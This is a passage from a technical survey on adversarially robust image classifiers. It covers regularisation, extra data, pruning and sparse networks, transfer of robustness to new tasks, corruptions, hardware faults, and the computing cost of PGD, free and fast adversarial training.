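Yang and colleagues had more success with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On CIFAR-10 with TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and cut the robust generalisation gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. With plain PGD training, it also narrowed the gap but slightly lowered robust accuracy. On SVHN, dropout helped both methods. With TRADES at β = 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

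### Flatter minima

Another approach is to look for weights where the loss is flat, so small changes to them barely raise it. The loss on new images differs slightly from the loss on the training images, and a flat minimum is less sensitive to that difference. Adversarial weight perturbation (2020) disturbs the weights during training in a direction that raises the loss, then updates them to lower it. S2AP later applied the same idea to importance scores.

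Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, changed the activation function instead. They replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with smooth functions such as x/(1 + e⁻ᵅˣ), whose bend at zero gets tighter as α increases. The second derivative at zero measures this tightness and equals α/2. Across two architectures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three forms of adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For this function, that means an α between 8 and 20.

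The loss was also flattest in that range. Yu and colleagues suggest that a gentler bend makes the network too close to linear, while a tighter one makes the loss too sharp. They ran each setting only once, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact limits. They tested dense networks, so a user who prunes would need to check whether the same range holds.

### Extra data

The extra images in Rice and colleagues' test were 500,000 unlabelled photographs, and an ordinary classifier supplied the labels. This worked even though the classifier made occasional mistakes. The second term of TRADES may help explain why unlabelled images can be so useful. It needs no true label, since it only penalises differences between the network's answers for the clean and altered versions of an image.

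The final network's robust accuracy in that test varied a lot from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The extra images therefore helped only when combined with early stopping. Together they raised robust accuracy to 59.8%, about 6.5 points more than early stopping alone.

Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images to protect clean accuracy too. It first trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a robust one and pulls its predictions on the unlabelled images towards those of the first. They proved that, for linear regression without noise, this reaches the best possible robust error without increasing clean error. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set, with the largest gains when labelled images were scarce.

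In Sehwag and colleagues' VGG16 networks, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 15.6 points compared with ordinary training. A newer form of adversarial training with 500,000 extra images recovered 3.3 of these points, about a fifth, and raised robust accuracy by almost eight points.

A generative model can supply almost unlimited images in place of collected ones, and an ordinary classifier can label them in the same way. Larger networks trained on many such images are considerably more accurate and robust than those described here, but they take far more computation.

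More recent work improves both accuracies without extra data. HICAT, the 2026 method of Luo and colleagues, builds on methods that train on images altered to make the network more confident in the right answer. Luo and colleagues found that this confidence often came from the background, which is a useful clue for some classes and misleading for others. HICAT estimates which is the case for each image and corrects the scores accordingly. It raised clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and narrowed the robust generalisation gap, compared with other adversarial training methods on the same architectures. These results don't show that adversarial training now generalises as well as ordinary training. In the 2025 experiments with S2AP, the dense ResNet18 had only 81.6% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

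### The further loss from sparsity

Sparsity also lowers accuracy, and it seems to lower robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues trained small networks from scratch at 75% sparsity, an ordinarily trained network kept 92% of its clean accuracy, while an adversarially trained one kept only 74% of its robust accuracy. These figures don't show how sparsity affects the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network.

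The table gives the share of the dense network's accuracy that remained after pruning with HYDRA, calculated from the accuracies Sehwag and colleagues report.

| Network | Sparsity | Clean accuracy kept | Robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, extra images | 90% | 97% | 95% |
| | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, no extra images | 90% | 96% | 102% |
| | 99% | 75% | 86% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 95% | 78% | 67% |
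| | 99% | 52% | 41% |

Robust accuracy fell faster in the first and third networks but more slowly in the second. The second network was trained on fewer images and may have overfitted, so that many of its weights contributed little to robustness on new images and could be pruned with little loss of robust accuracy. The form of adversarial training also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Although the second network kept a larger share of its accuracy, the VGG16 with the extra images and newer training was still 13.3 points ahead in clean accuracy and 3.8 points ahead in robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. For someone who needs a very sparse network, a better training recipe can therefore matter as much as the choice of pruning method.

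## What carries over to new tasks, attacks and data

Most of the tests so far used the same task and the same kind of attack in training and testing. In practice, a user may take a robust network trained on ImageNet, prune it and adapt it to another task. Researchers call a network "transferable" in several different senses:

- Its features help it to learn a new task.
- Its robustness survives the move to the new task.
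- Its robustness holds against kinds of attack that it did not meet in training.
- It stays accurate on images that differ from the training images, for example because of noise or bad weather.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. In one experiment described below, a robust ImageNet network had 87% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy on a new task.

### Clean accuracy on a new task

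A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which the final layer turns into class scores. To reuse the network on a new task, a user can freeze the features and train only a new final layer, or fine-tune all the weights. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses both methods to compare ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 image classification tasks, measuring only clean accuracy. The table shows six of the tasks.

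| New task | New final layer, ordinary | New final layer, robust | All weights, ordinary | All weights, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

The robust networks did better than standard ones on all 12 tasks when only a new final layer was trained. When all the weights were fine-tuned, they were clearly better on eight tasks and about equal on four. They were also better starting points for networks that detect and outline objects.

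Robust networks can transfer better even though they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, although training for one reduces the other.

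The best perturbation budget depends on the new task. Salman and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation (L2), and the best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and roughly a tenth of that size for the other tasks. A robust network learns to ignore small differences, which is harmful when those differences distinguish the classes, as they may for two aircraft models. When they shrank all the images to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the other tasks behaved like CIFAR, so part of the large gain on CIFAR may come from the lack of fine detail in enlarged images. The table shows results for the best architecture and budget for each task, so a user who downloads a single robust network will probably see smaller gains.

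### Whether robustness survives the move

A classifier that reads frozen features is hard to fool if an attack can hardly move those features. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, measure this with an adversarial sensitivity score. For each image, an attack searches for the perturbation that moves the features furthest, and the score is the average distance:

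**sensitivity = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖ ]**

Here g(x) is the list of features for image x. The score needs no labels, so a user can compute it before training anything on the new task.

How much movement is safe depends on the final layer. Suppose there are two features and two classes, with weights (3, 0) for the correct class and (0, 4) for the other. An image with features (2, 0.5) scores 6 and 2, a lead of 4. Moving the features changes this lead by at most the distance moved times the length of (3, −4), the difference between the two lists of weights, which is 5. No movement shorter than 4/5 = 0.8 can change the answer. For any number of classes, the answer is safe if

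**largest movement of the features < (lead over class j) / ‖W_correct − W_j‖ for every other class j**

An image that fails this condition may still withstand an attack. When Nern and colleagues moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, 42.2% of the images withstood the attack but only 13.4% met the condition. All the images that met it withstood the attack.

The next table shows the sensitivity of the frozen features on each new task, and clean and robust accuracy after three kinds of transfer. The CIFAR-100 network had a sensitivity of 1.0 on its own training task, and the ImageNet network had 1.27 on its own. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of scenery.

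| Pretraining and new task | Sensitivity | New final layer | All weights | Final layer, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
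| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

When only the final layer was replaced, networks stayed robust if their sensitivity on the new task was close to that on the old one, and lost most of their robustness if it was more than ten times as high. Sensitivity did not predict the effect of fine-tuning all the weights. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 23 points but destroyed almost all its robustness, while fine-tuning the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 made it more robust. High sensitivity may therefore be a sign that the features need fine-tuning.

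Robustness on ImageNet is a useful guide for choosing between networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the accuracy networks lose under attack on ImageNet and the accuracy they lose on new tasks with a new final layer. But this correlation doesn't guarantee that a particular network stays robust. Nern and colleagues' ImageNet network was robust on ImageNet but failed completely on Fashion-MNIST.

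Theory gives some reason to expect robustness to carry over to new tasks. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) studies images that each combine a few hidden patterns. If adversarial pretraining makes each neuron respond to a single pattern, a final layer trained on clean images inherits the robustness. Ordinary pretraining can leave features that mix patterns and are easier to disturb. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining lets them classify robustly on unseen tasks, while ordinary pretraining falls short of the best possible robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples. Both results assume data much simpler than photographs.

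### A penalty instead of attacks

Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet is expensive. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, limit the movement of the features with a penalty on the weights instead:

**penalty = (γ/2) · Σ (largest singular value of layer l)², over all layers except the last**

The setting γ determines the strength of the penalty. If two hidden layers have largest singular values of 2 and 3, and the activation function does not amplify its input, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the features by at most 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. Lowering the values to 1.5 and 2 halves this limit. The penalty leaves out the last layer because that layer will be replaced for the new task. Updating the estimates of the singular values only occasionally, for example once every ten weight updates, keeps the added computation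 small.

A ReLU network without bias terms can lower the penalty by scaling down all its hidden layers and scaling up the last layer to compensate. This doesn't change its answers or make it more robust, so experiments are needed to show whether the penalty helps.

Yang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, changing the hidden layers only very slightly. All versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, but it took considerably larger perturbations to fool those pretrained with the penalty. Applying the penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness, so it seems best to use it only in pretraining. Results were similar for images of dogs, flowers and indoor scenes. The gain in robustness was small when pretraining used no labels.

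These tests used an attack that relies only on the network's outputs, not its gradients. An attacker who knows the weights might find much smaller perturbations. The method adds little computation to ordinary pretraining, but Yang and colleagues did not compare its robustness or running time with those of adversarial training, and nobody has shown that it can replace adversarial training. It does address a known weakness. Barsbey and colleagues found that when networks had a few dominant directions, their vulnerability carried over to a new task.

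### Sparse networks on new tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training*, extended the lottery ticket hypothesis to this setting. A double-win ticket is a sparse part of a pretrained network that does as well as the whole network in three ways: clean accuracy after ordinary training on the new task, and both clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training there. They searched for such tickets in a ResNet-50:

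1. Pretrain the network on ImageNet in the ordinary way, with single-step attacks or with PGD.
2. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values.
3. Reset the other weights to their pretrained values and retrain them on ImageNet in the ordinary way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network reaches the target sparsity.
5. Train the resulting mask, with the pretrained weights, on the new task.

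The table gives the highest sparsity in per cent at which they found a double-win ticket.

| New task | Ordinary pretraining | Single-step attacks | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.8 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| SVHN | 0 | 79.0 | 96.5 |

PGD pretraining has an advantage of only a single round of pruning on CIFAR-10, but a decisive one on SVHN. A ticket only has to come within one standard deviation of its own dense network, so an advantage on this measure does not by itself mean a more accurate network. But the tickets from PGD pretraining were generally more accurate and more robust than the others.

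The mask matters as well as the weights. With the same PGD-pretrained weights, a random mask worked only up to 20% sparsity on CIFAR-10 and failed at every sparsity on CIFAR-100. Pruning by magnitude in one step worked up to 89.3% and 79.0% respectively, one round short of the repeated search. Adversarial retraining in step 3 gave the same maximum sparsity as ordinary retraining, so it wasn't worth the extra computation. This agrees with the results for Robust Bird, which also finds its mask without attacks.

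Tickets were especially useful when the new task had little data. With 10% or 1% of the training images, tickets from robust pretraining beat their dense counterparts by up to 22.5 points in clean accuracy and 9.0 points in robust accuracy, the largest gains across all settings. Chen and colleagues measured robustness with twenty-step PGD, so AutoAttack might give lower figures. They also trained adversarially on each new task, so the results show that a sparse robust network is a good starting point for such training but don't show whether its robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning.

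In *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) mainly asked whether sparse subnetworks of robust networks ("robust tickets") have higher clean accuracy on new tasks than those of ordinarily pretrained networks ("natural tickets"). They found masks for the robust tickets by one-shot magnitude pruning, by repeated pruning with adversarial retraining, and by learning a mask for each new task while keeping the weights fixed.

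With one-shot pruning and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, robust tickets led by 2.0 points on ResNet50 at 70% sparsity and by 2.4 points on ResNet18 at 99%. With frozen features, the lead on ResNet50 was more than 11.75 points at sparsities up to 92%. The two kinds of ticket also have different weights, so these results don't show that the robust masks are better. In Salman and colleagues' dense networks, robust pretraining added 21 points on CIFAR-100 with frozen features, so pruning seems to preserve part of this advantage rather than create it.

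Robust tickets don't always do better than natural ones. On 12 tasks with frozen features and high sparsity, they did better on seven, equally well on three and worse on two. Their advantage shrank when Fu and colleagues removed whole channels. With repeated pruning of ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, natural tickets did better above 95% sparsity.

In another comparison at 89% sparsity, a robust ResNet18 ticket kept 47.7% accuracy under attack and a natural one kept 19.9%. Ordinarily trained networks usually score close to zero at a budget of 8/255, so this attack was probably mild. Fu and colleagues' figures support their claim that robust tickets are also better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of images, but only for ResNet50. For ResNet18 at 89% sparsity, the detection score was 0.66 for the robust ticket and 0.80 for the natural one, where 0.5 is random guessing.

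A pruned network can lose more accuracy on new tasks than on the original one. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) describes a large vision transformer, pruned without regard to robustness, that lost 5.6% on ImageNet at 60% sparsity but 16.4% on CIFAR-100. In another, larger model, the average loss on new tasks was smaller than the loss on ImageNet. Users therefore have to test the pruned network on the new task.

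### Adversarial fine-tuning and unfamiliar attacks

If robustness does not carry over to a new task, the user has to train adversarially on that task. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that when the pretrained network is not robust, it may start learning the new task only in later epochs and can end up little better than random guessing. The paper proposes changing the perturbation budget during training. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), fine-tuning with single-step attacks took a quarter of the training time needed with PGD and lowered robustness by an average of only 0.4 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255.

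Adversarial training protects only against the kind of perturbation it uses. For example, a network may be trained against changes of up to 4/255 in every colour value. An attack limited to an L2 norm of 2 can change four colour values by the full brightness range, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, and the training included no changes that large. If the user knows which attacks to expect, training can include all of them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that methods against unknown attacks instead add penalties meant to make the robustness more general.

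*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the broadest test of this problem, fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, with two forms of adversarial training and three fine-tuning schedules. All the training used attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 4/255. The tests also included L1 and L2 attacks and 11 common corruptions, such as blur, snow and image compression.

Robust pretraining was clearly best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the final layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ordinary pretraining with labels did best. This limits what we can conclude from Salman and colleagues' results, because they measured clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. The benchmark's comparison isn't entirely fair to robust pretraining, however, because all five robust networks were pretrained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, while some of the others were pretrained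 on a much larger version. Convolutional networks also did better than transformers in the benchmark, and TRADES did better than plain adversarial training, especially in large networks.

When a network is fine-tuned from a public model, an attacker can also download the same pretrained weights, compute perturbations on them and try these on the fine-tuned network. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) tested this attack on 352 networks built on 21 families of public models and found them vulnerable, so keeping the fine-tuned weights secret is weak protection.

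### Corrupted and shifted images

In *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that change their connections during training are more accurate on corrupted images than dense networks. The study did not use adversarial training. One of the methods tested, RigL, swaps connections by the same rule as Flying Bird. The table shows accuracy on corrupted images or videos.

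| Data | Network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 40% | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 40% | 51.7 | 52.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 10% | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| UCF101 (videos) | 3D ResNet50 | 10% | 51.1 | 52.7 |

Across nine settings and three methods, the sparse network did better in 26 of 27 comparisons and tied in the other. The gains on images were at most about one point, so their consistency is more impressive than their size. The sparsity levels were also far below the 90% that interests most people who prune networks.

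The improvement was largest for noise. To explain this, Wu and colleagues tested the networks on images without fine detail. Sparse networks lost less accuracy than dense ones, so they seem to rely less on the fine detail that noise disturbs. This doesn't make them robust to attacks, which can also alter coarse patterns.

At higher sparsity, the pruning method may matter more. *SAFE* (2025) looks for sparse networks in flat regions of the loss, and these performed better than networks pruned with ADMM on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and under PGD attacks. Piras and colleagues also report better results on corrupted images with S2AP. Such comparisons are only fair if every method trains on the same images, so *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) retrained HYDRA and Flying Bird+ on the same altered images of faces and flowers as its own method.

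A shift can also change the kind of image, for example from photographs to drawings. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust networks on several kinds of images and attacked them on a kind they had not seen. Some robustness carried over, but the amount did not clearly depend on how similar the images were by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of the difference between two sets of images. Fu and colleagues had suggested using FID to predict when robust tickets transfer better, because these tickets had the advantage on the tasks least similar to ImageNet. Fu and colleagues measured clean accuracy in those tests, so the two findings are compatible, but FID is not a safe way to predict robustness.

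Robustness to one kind of data shift is a poor predictor of robustness to another. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that no method they tested helped with every kind of shift. Some methods that helped with changes in texture did not help with photographs taken in other places.

An attacker can also start from an image that belongs to none of the network's classes and perturb it until the network assigns it to a chosen class. Ordinary robust accuracy does not measure vulnerability to these attacks. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), they succeeded up to four times as often against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images.

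### Hardware faults

On a small device, a stuck-at-zero fault can permanently set a weight to zero, which has the same effect as random pruning without fine-tuning. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated such faults in a small digit classifier. They trained it adversarially, pruned it by magnitude, retrained it and then set a randomly chosen share of the remaining weights to zero. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD, with standard deviations over five runs for the faulty networks.

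| Sparsity | No faults | 40% faults, clean | 40% faults, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4 / 91.2 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 40% | 98.3 / 91.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 80% | 98.3 / 89.6 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Pruning did not clearly make the network more sensitive to faults. The better result at 40% sparsity could be due to chance, since the dense network's accuracy varied by about 30 points between runs. Adversarial training did seem to increase sensitivity, since the adversarially trained network lost clean accuracy faster than an ordinarily trained one beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that faults easily disturb the decision boundary that adversarial training creates, but they have not tested this. Classifying digits is an easy task, so a pruned network for photographs may have less capacity to spare.

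### Tests before reusing a sparse robust network

1. Measure clean accuracy on the new task. Compare the network with an ordinarily pretrained one, pruned to the same sparsity and fine-tuned in the same way.
2. Compute the sensitivity of the pruned network's features on unlabelled images from the old and the new task. If it is much higher on the new task, don't rely on frozen features.
3. Run AutoAttack on the new task after training a new final layer, and again after fine-tuning all the weights. Fine-tuning can raise clean accuracy while it removes the robustness.
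4. If too little robustness is left, fine-tune adversarially with the mask fixed, and do the same with the dense network to see how much of any remaining loss comes from sparsity.
5. Attack with L1 and L2 perturbations as well as the kind used in training. If the pretrained weights are public, also try perturbations computed on them.
6. Test on common corruptions and on real images from the place where the network will work. Report each type separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
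7. If the hardware is prone to faults, set a small random share of the remaining weights to zero and repeat this with many random patterns. Look at the worst results as well as the average.

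## The computing cost of training and what sparsity saves

Sparsity can reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, but only while the network is already sparse, and only on hardware that can skip the missing weights.

### The cost of a full run

One unit of computation here is one epoch of ordinary training. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about 11 gradient passes instead of one, so an epoch of adversarial training takes 11 units. The usual schedule of 100 epochs of training, 20 of mask search and 100 of fine-tuning then takes 220 × 11 = 2,420 units. The table also shows how much computation would be needed if hardware could skip every removed weight at 90% sparsity.

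| Training | No weights skipped | Removed weights skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, dense, 100 epochs | 100 | – |
| Adversarial, dense, 100 epochs | 1,100 | – |
| Adversarial, then mask search and fine-tuning | 2,420 | 1,430 |
| Adversarial, sparse from the start, 100 epochs | 1,100 | 110 |

Fine-tuning takes 110 units of computation instead of 1,100, but the dense training before it still takes 1,100. Removing 90% of the weights therefore saves only 41% of the computation. Training a network that is sparse from the start takes 110 units, little more than ordinary training of the dense network.

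The table counts the mask search as dense because the search also needs gradients for removed connections. The attacks during the search use only the remaining weights, so ideal hardware could save much of those 220 units, but the total would still exceed 1,200. Pruning in several rounds takes far more computation, and three full-length rounds of search and fine-tuning would take 5,060 units without skipping. According to the survey by Piras and colleagues, most recent methods prune only once to avoid this extra computation, and comparisons of the two approaches found negligible differences in results.

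A network with 90% sparsity can still need more than 10% of the dense network's operations. A filter reuses each of its weights at every position in the image, so a weight in an early layer, where the image is still large, requires more operations than one in a late layer. Flying Bird keeps a larger share of the early-layer weights and needs 18% of the dense network's operations, which would raise the 110 units to about 200. It also needs dense gradients for regrowth, but it computes them only once every 2,000 updates, which adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

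S2AP needs at least one more pass per update to find the change to the scores. In tests by Piras and colleagues, the 20-epoch mask search for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.27 hours without S2AP and 3.96 hours with it, an increase of 21%. Across seven combinations of network and dataset, the increase ranged from 6% to 23%.

The figure of 11 passes is a little high, because an attack step takes less work than an ordinary update. An ordinary update takes about the work of three forward passes: one for the forward pass itself, one to carry the gradient back through the layers and one to compute the weight gradients. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes only two. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the work of 27 forward passes for a TRADES update with ten attack steps, or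 nine times an ordinary update. That would lower the 2,420 units to 1,980.

In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), training a large network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes in the ordinary way and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, 6.9 times as long. This falls between the estimate of 8 times from counting every pass equally and the estimate of 5.7 times from leaving out the unneeded weight gradients.

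### Why ordinary hardware saves less

GPUs are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. They multiply zeros scattered through a block like any other numbers. To skip the zeros, a GPU has to look up the position of each remaining weight and fetch the matching inputs from different places in memory, which can take longer than the multiplications it avoids. With unstructured pruning on an ordinary GPU, the total may therefore stay close to 2,420 units instead of falling to 1,430.

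Some GPUs directly support a compromise that keeps two weights in every group of four, which gives a sparsity of only 50%. The chip stores the two remaining weights with their positions and does half as many multiplications, so the calculation can run at most twice as fast.

Training gains less from this pattern than inference does. The backward pass, which is part of every PGD step, uses the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and a mask that keeps two in every four weights along the rows usually doesn't do so along the columns. If the forward pass takes half of a step's time and only that half runs twice as fast, the whole step takes three quarters as long as before. A mask that follows the pattern in both directions would allow both passes to speed up, but it leaves less choice about which weights to keep.

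Removing whole channels leaves a smaller dense network that any GPU can run faster. Piras and colleagues pruned channels until the networks needed 4 or 15 times fewer operations. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, without S2AP.

| Network and method | Dense | 4 times fewer operations | 15 times fewer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP | 49.4 | 49.6 | 48.3 |
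| ResNet18, HYDRA | 49.4 | 49.3 | 38.7 |
| VGG16, HARP | 45.1 | 47.4 | 37.4 |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 45.1 | 47.0 | 33.2 |

A fourfold reduction in operations caused almost no loss in these runs, and HARP lost only about a point on ResNet18 even at fifteenfold. For someone with ordinary hardware, such reductions are more useful than 90% sparsity with scattered zeros. But Piras and colleagues counted operations and did not time the pruned networks. Small layers often leave part of a GPU idle, so a fifteenfold reduction in operations is unlikely to make the network fifteen times faster.

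### Storage and inference

Storage is the easiest saving to get because it needs no special hardware. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights takes up 40 megabytes. At 90% sparsity, the remaining weights take up 4 megabytes and a mask with one bit per original weight takes up 1.25, for a total of 5.25 megabytes, or 13% of the original size. A device that can't calculate with the compressed form has to fill the zeros back in before it runs the network, so its working memory must still hold 40 megabytes.

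At inference, an adversarially trained network classifies new images without computing attacks, so it runs as fast as an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture. Pruning can save enough computation at this stage to offset any it added during training.

For example, pruning a dense robust network adds 1,320 units of training when no weights are skipped. With 50,000 training images and work equal to three forward passes per image, that equals 198 million forward passes. If the pruned network needs 90% less work to classify each image, it saves that much computation after 220 million images. A single camera that processes 20 images a second would take about four months to reach that total, and a thousand such cameras would take about three hours. On hardware that gains nothing from scattered zeros, pruning never makes up for the extra computation.

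### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the attack itself. In ordinary training, the backward pass already runs through almost the whole network to compute the weight gradients. Extending it to the input gives the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Their "free" adversarial training uses this one pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

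A single pass gives only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each repeat starts from the perturbation produced by the previous one, and the next batch starts from the last of these. To keep the total number of updates the same, the method divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a 200-epoch run goes through the training images only 25 times.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD as the attack.

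| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8 | 41.2 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9 | 46.3 | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

With m = 8 repeats, free training produced a network about as robust as PGD training did, in a seventh of the time. More repeats lowered clean accuracy, probably because the network trained on the same few images too many times in a row. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust network in two days with four GPUs, whereas earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

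### Fast training and its sudden failure

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the single-step attack, which researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. They started it from a random perturbation, took one step of 10/255 and clipped the result to the budget of 8/255. Each update needs two gradient passes, so an epoch takes two units instead of 11.

They also raised and then lowered the learning rate over a short run, and used 16-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic. With these changes, a ResNet18 reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 6 minutes of training. Earlier PGD training had taken over 80 hours on the same hardware.

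Most of that speedup came from changes other than the single-step attack. With those changes and the same small network, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack was less than three times as fast. Free training took as long as PGD. On ImageNet at 2/255, single-step training matched free training's robust accuracy of 43% in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

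Single-step training can also fail completely, as the next table shows for CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues tested the networks with 50-step PGD.

| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | – | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

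Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, while clean accuracy stays high. In both failed runs, the attack almost always changed pixel values by the full 8/255, so the network almost never trained on smaller changes. A step of 8 from the unaltered image ends exactly at the limit, and a step of 16 reaches or passes it from any starting point between −8 and 8. With a step of 10, a value that starts at −5 ends at +5, inside the limit.

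In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained such a network with single steps of a fixed size and then attacked it with steps of other sizes. After the failure, accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly at the distance it trained on, but not between that distance and the original image. Its accuracy under the training attack can even exceed its accuracy on clean images, so monitoring accuracy under that attack would give a false impression of success.

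Wong and colleagues suggest measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapses. With this method, the two runs that had failed reached about 39% and 40% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71% because training ended so early.

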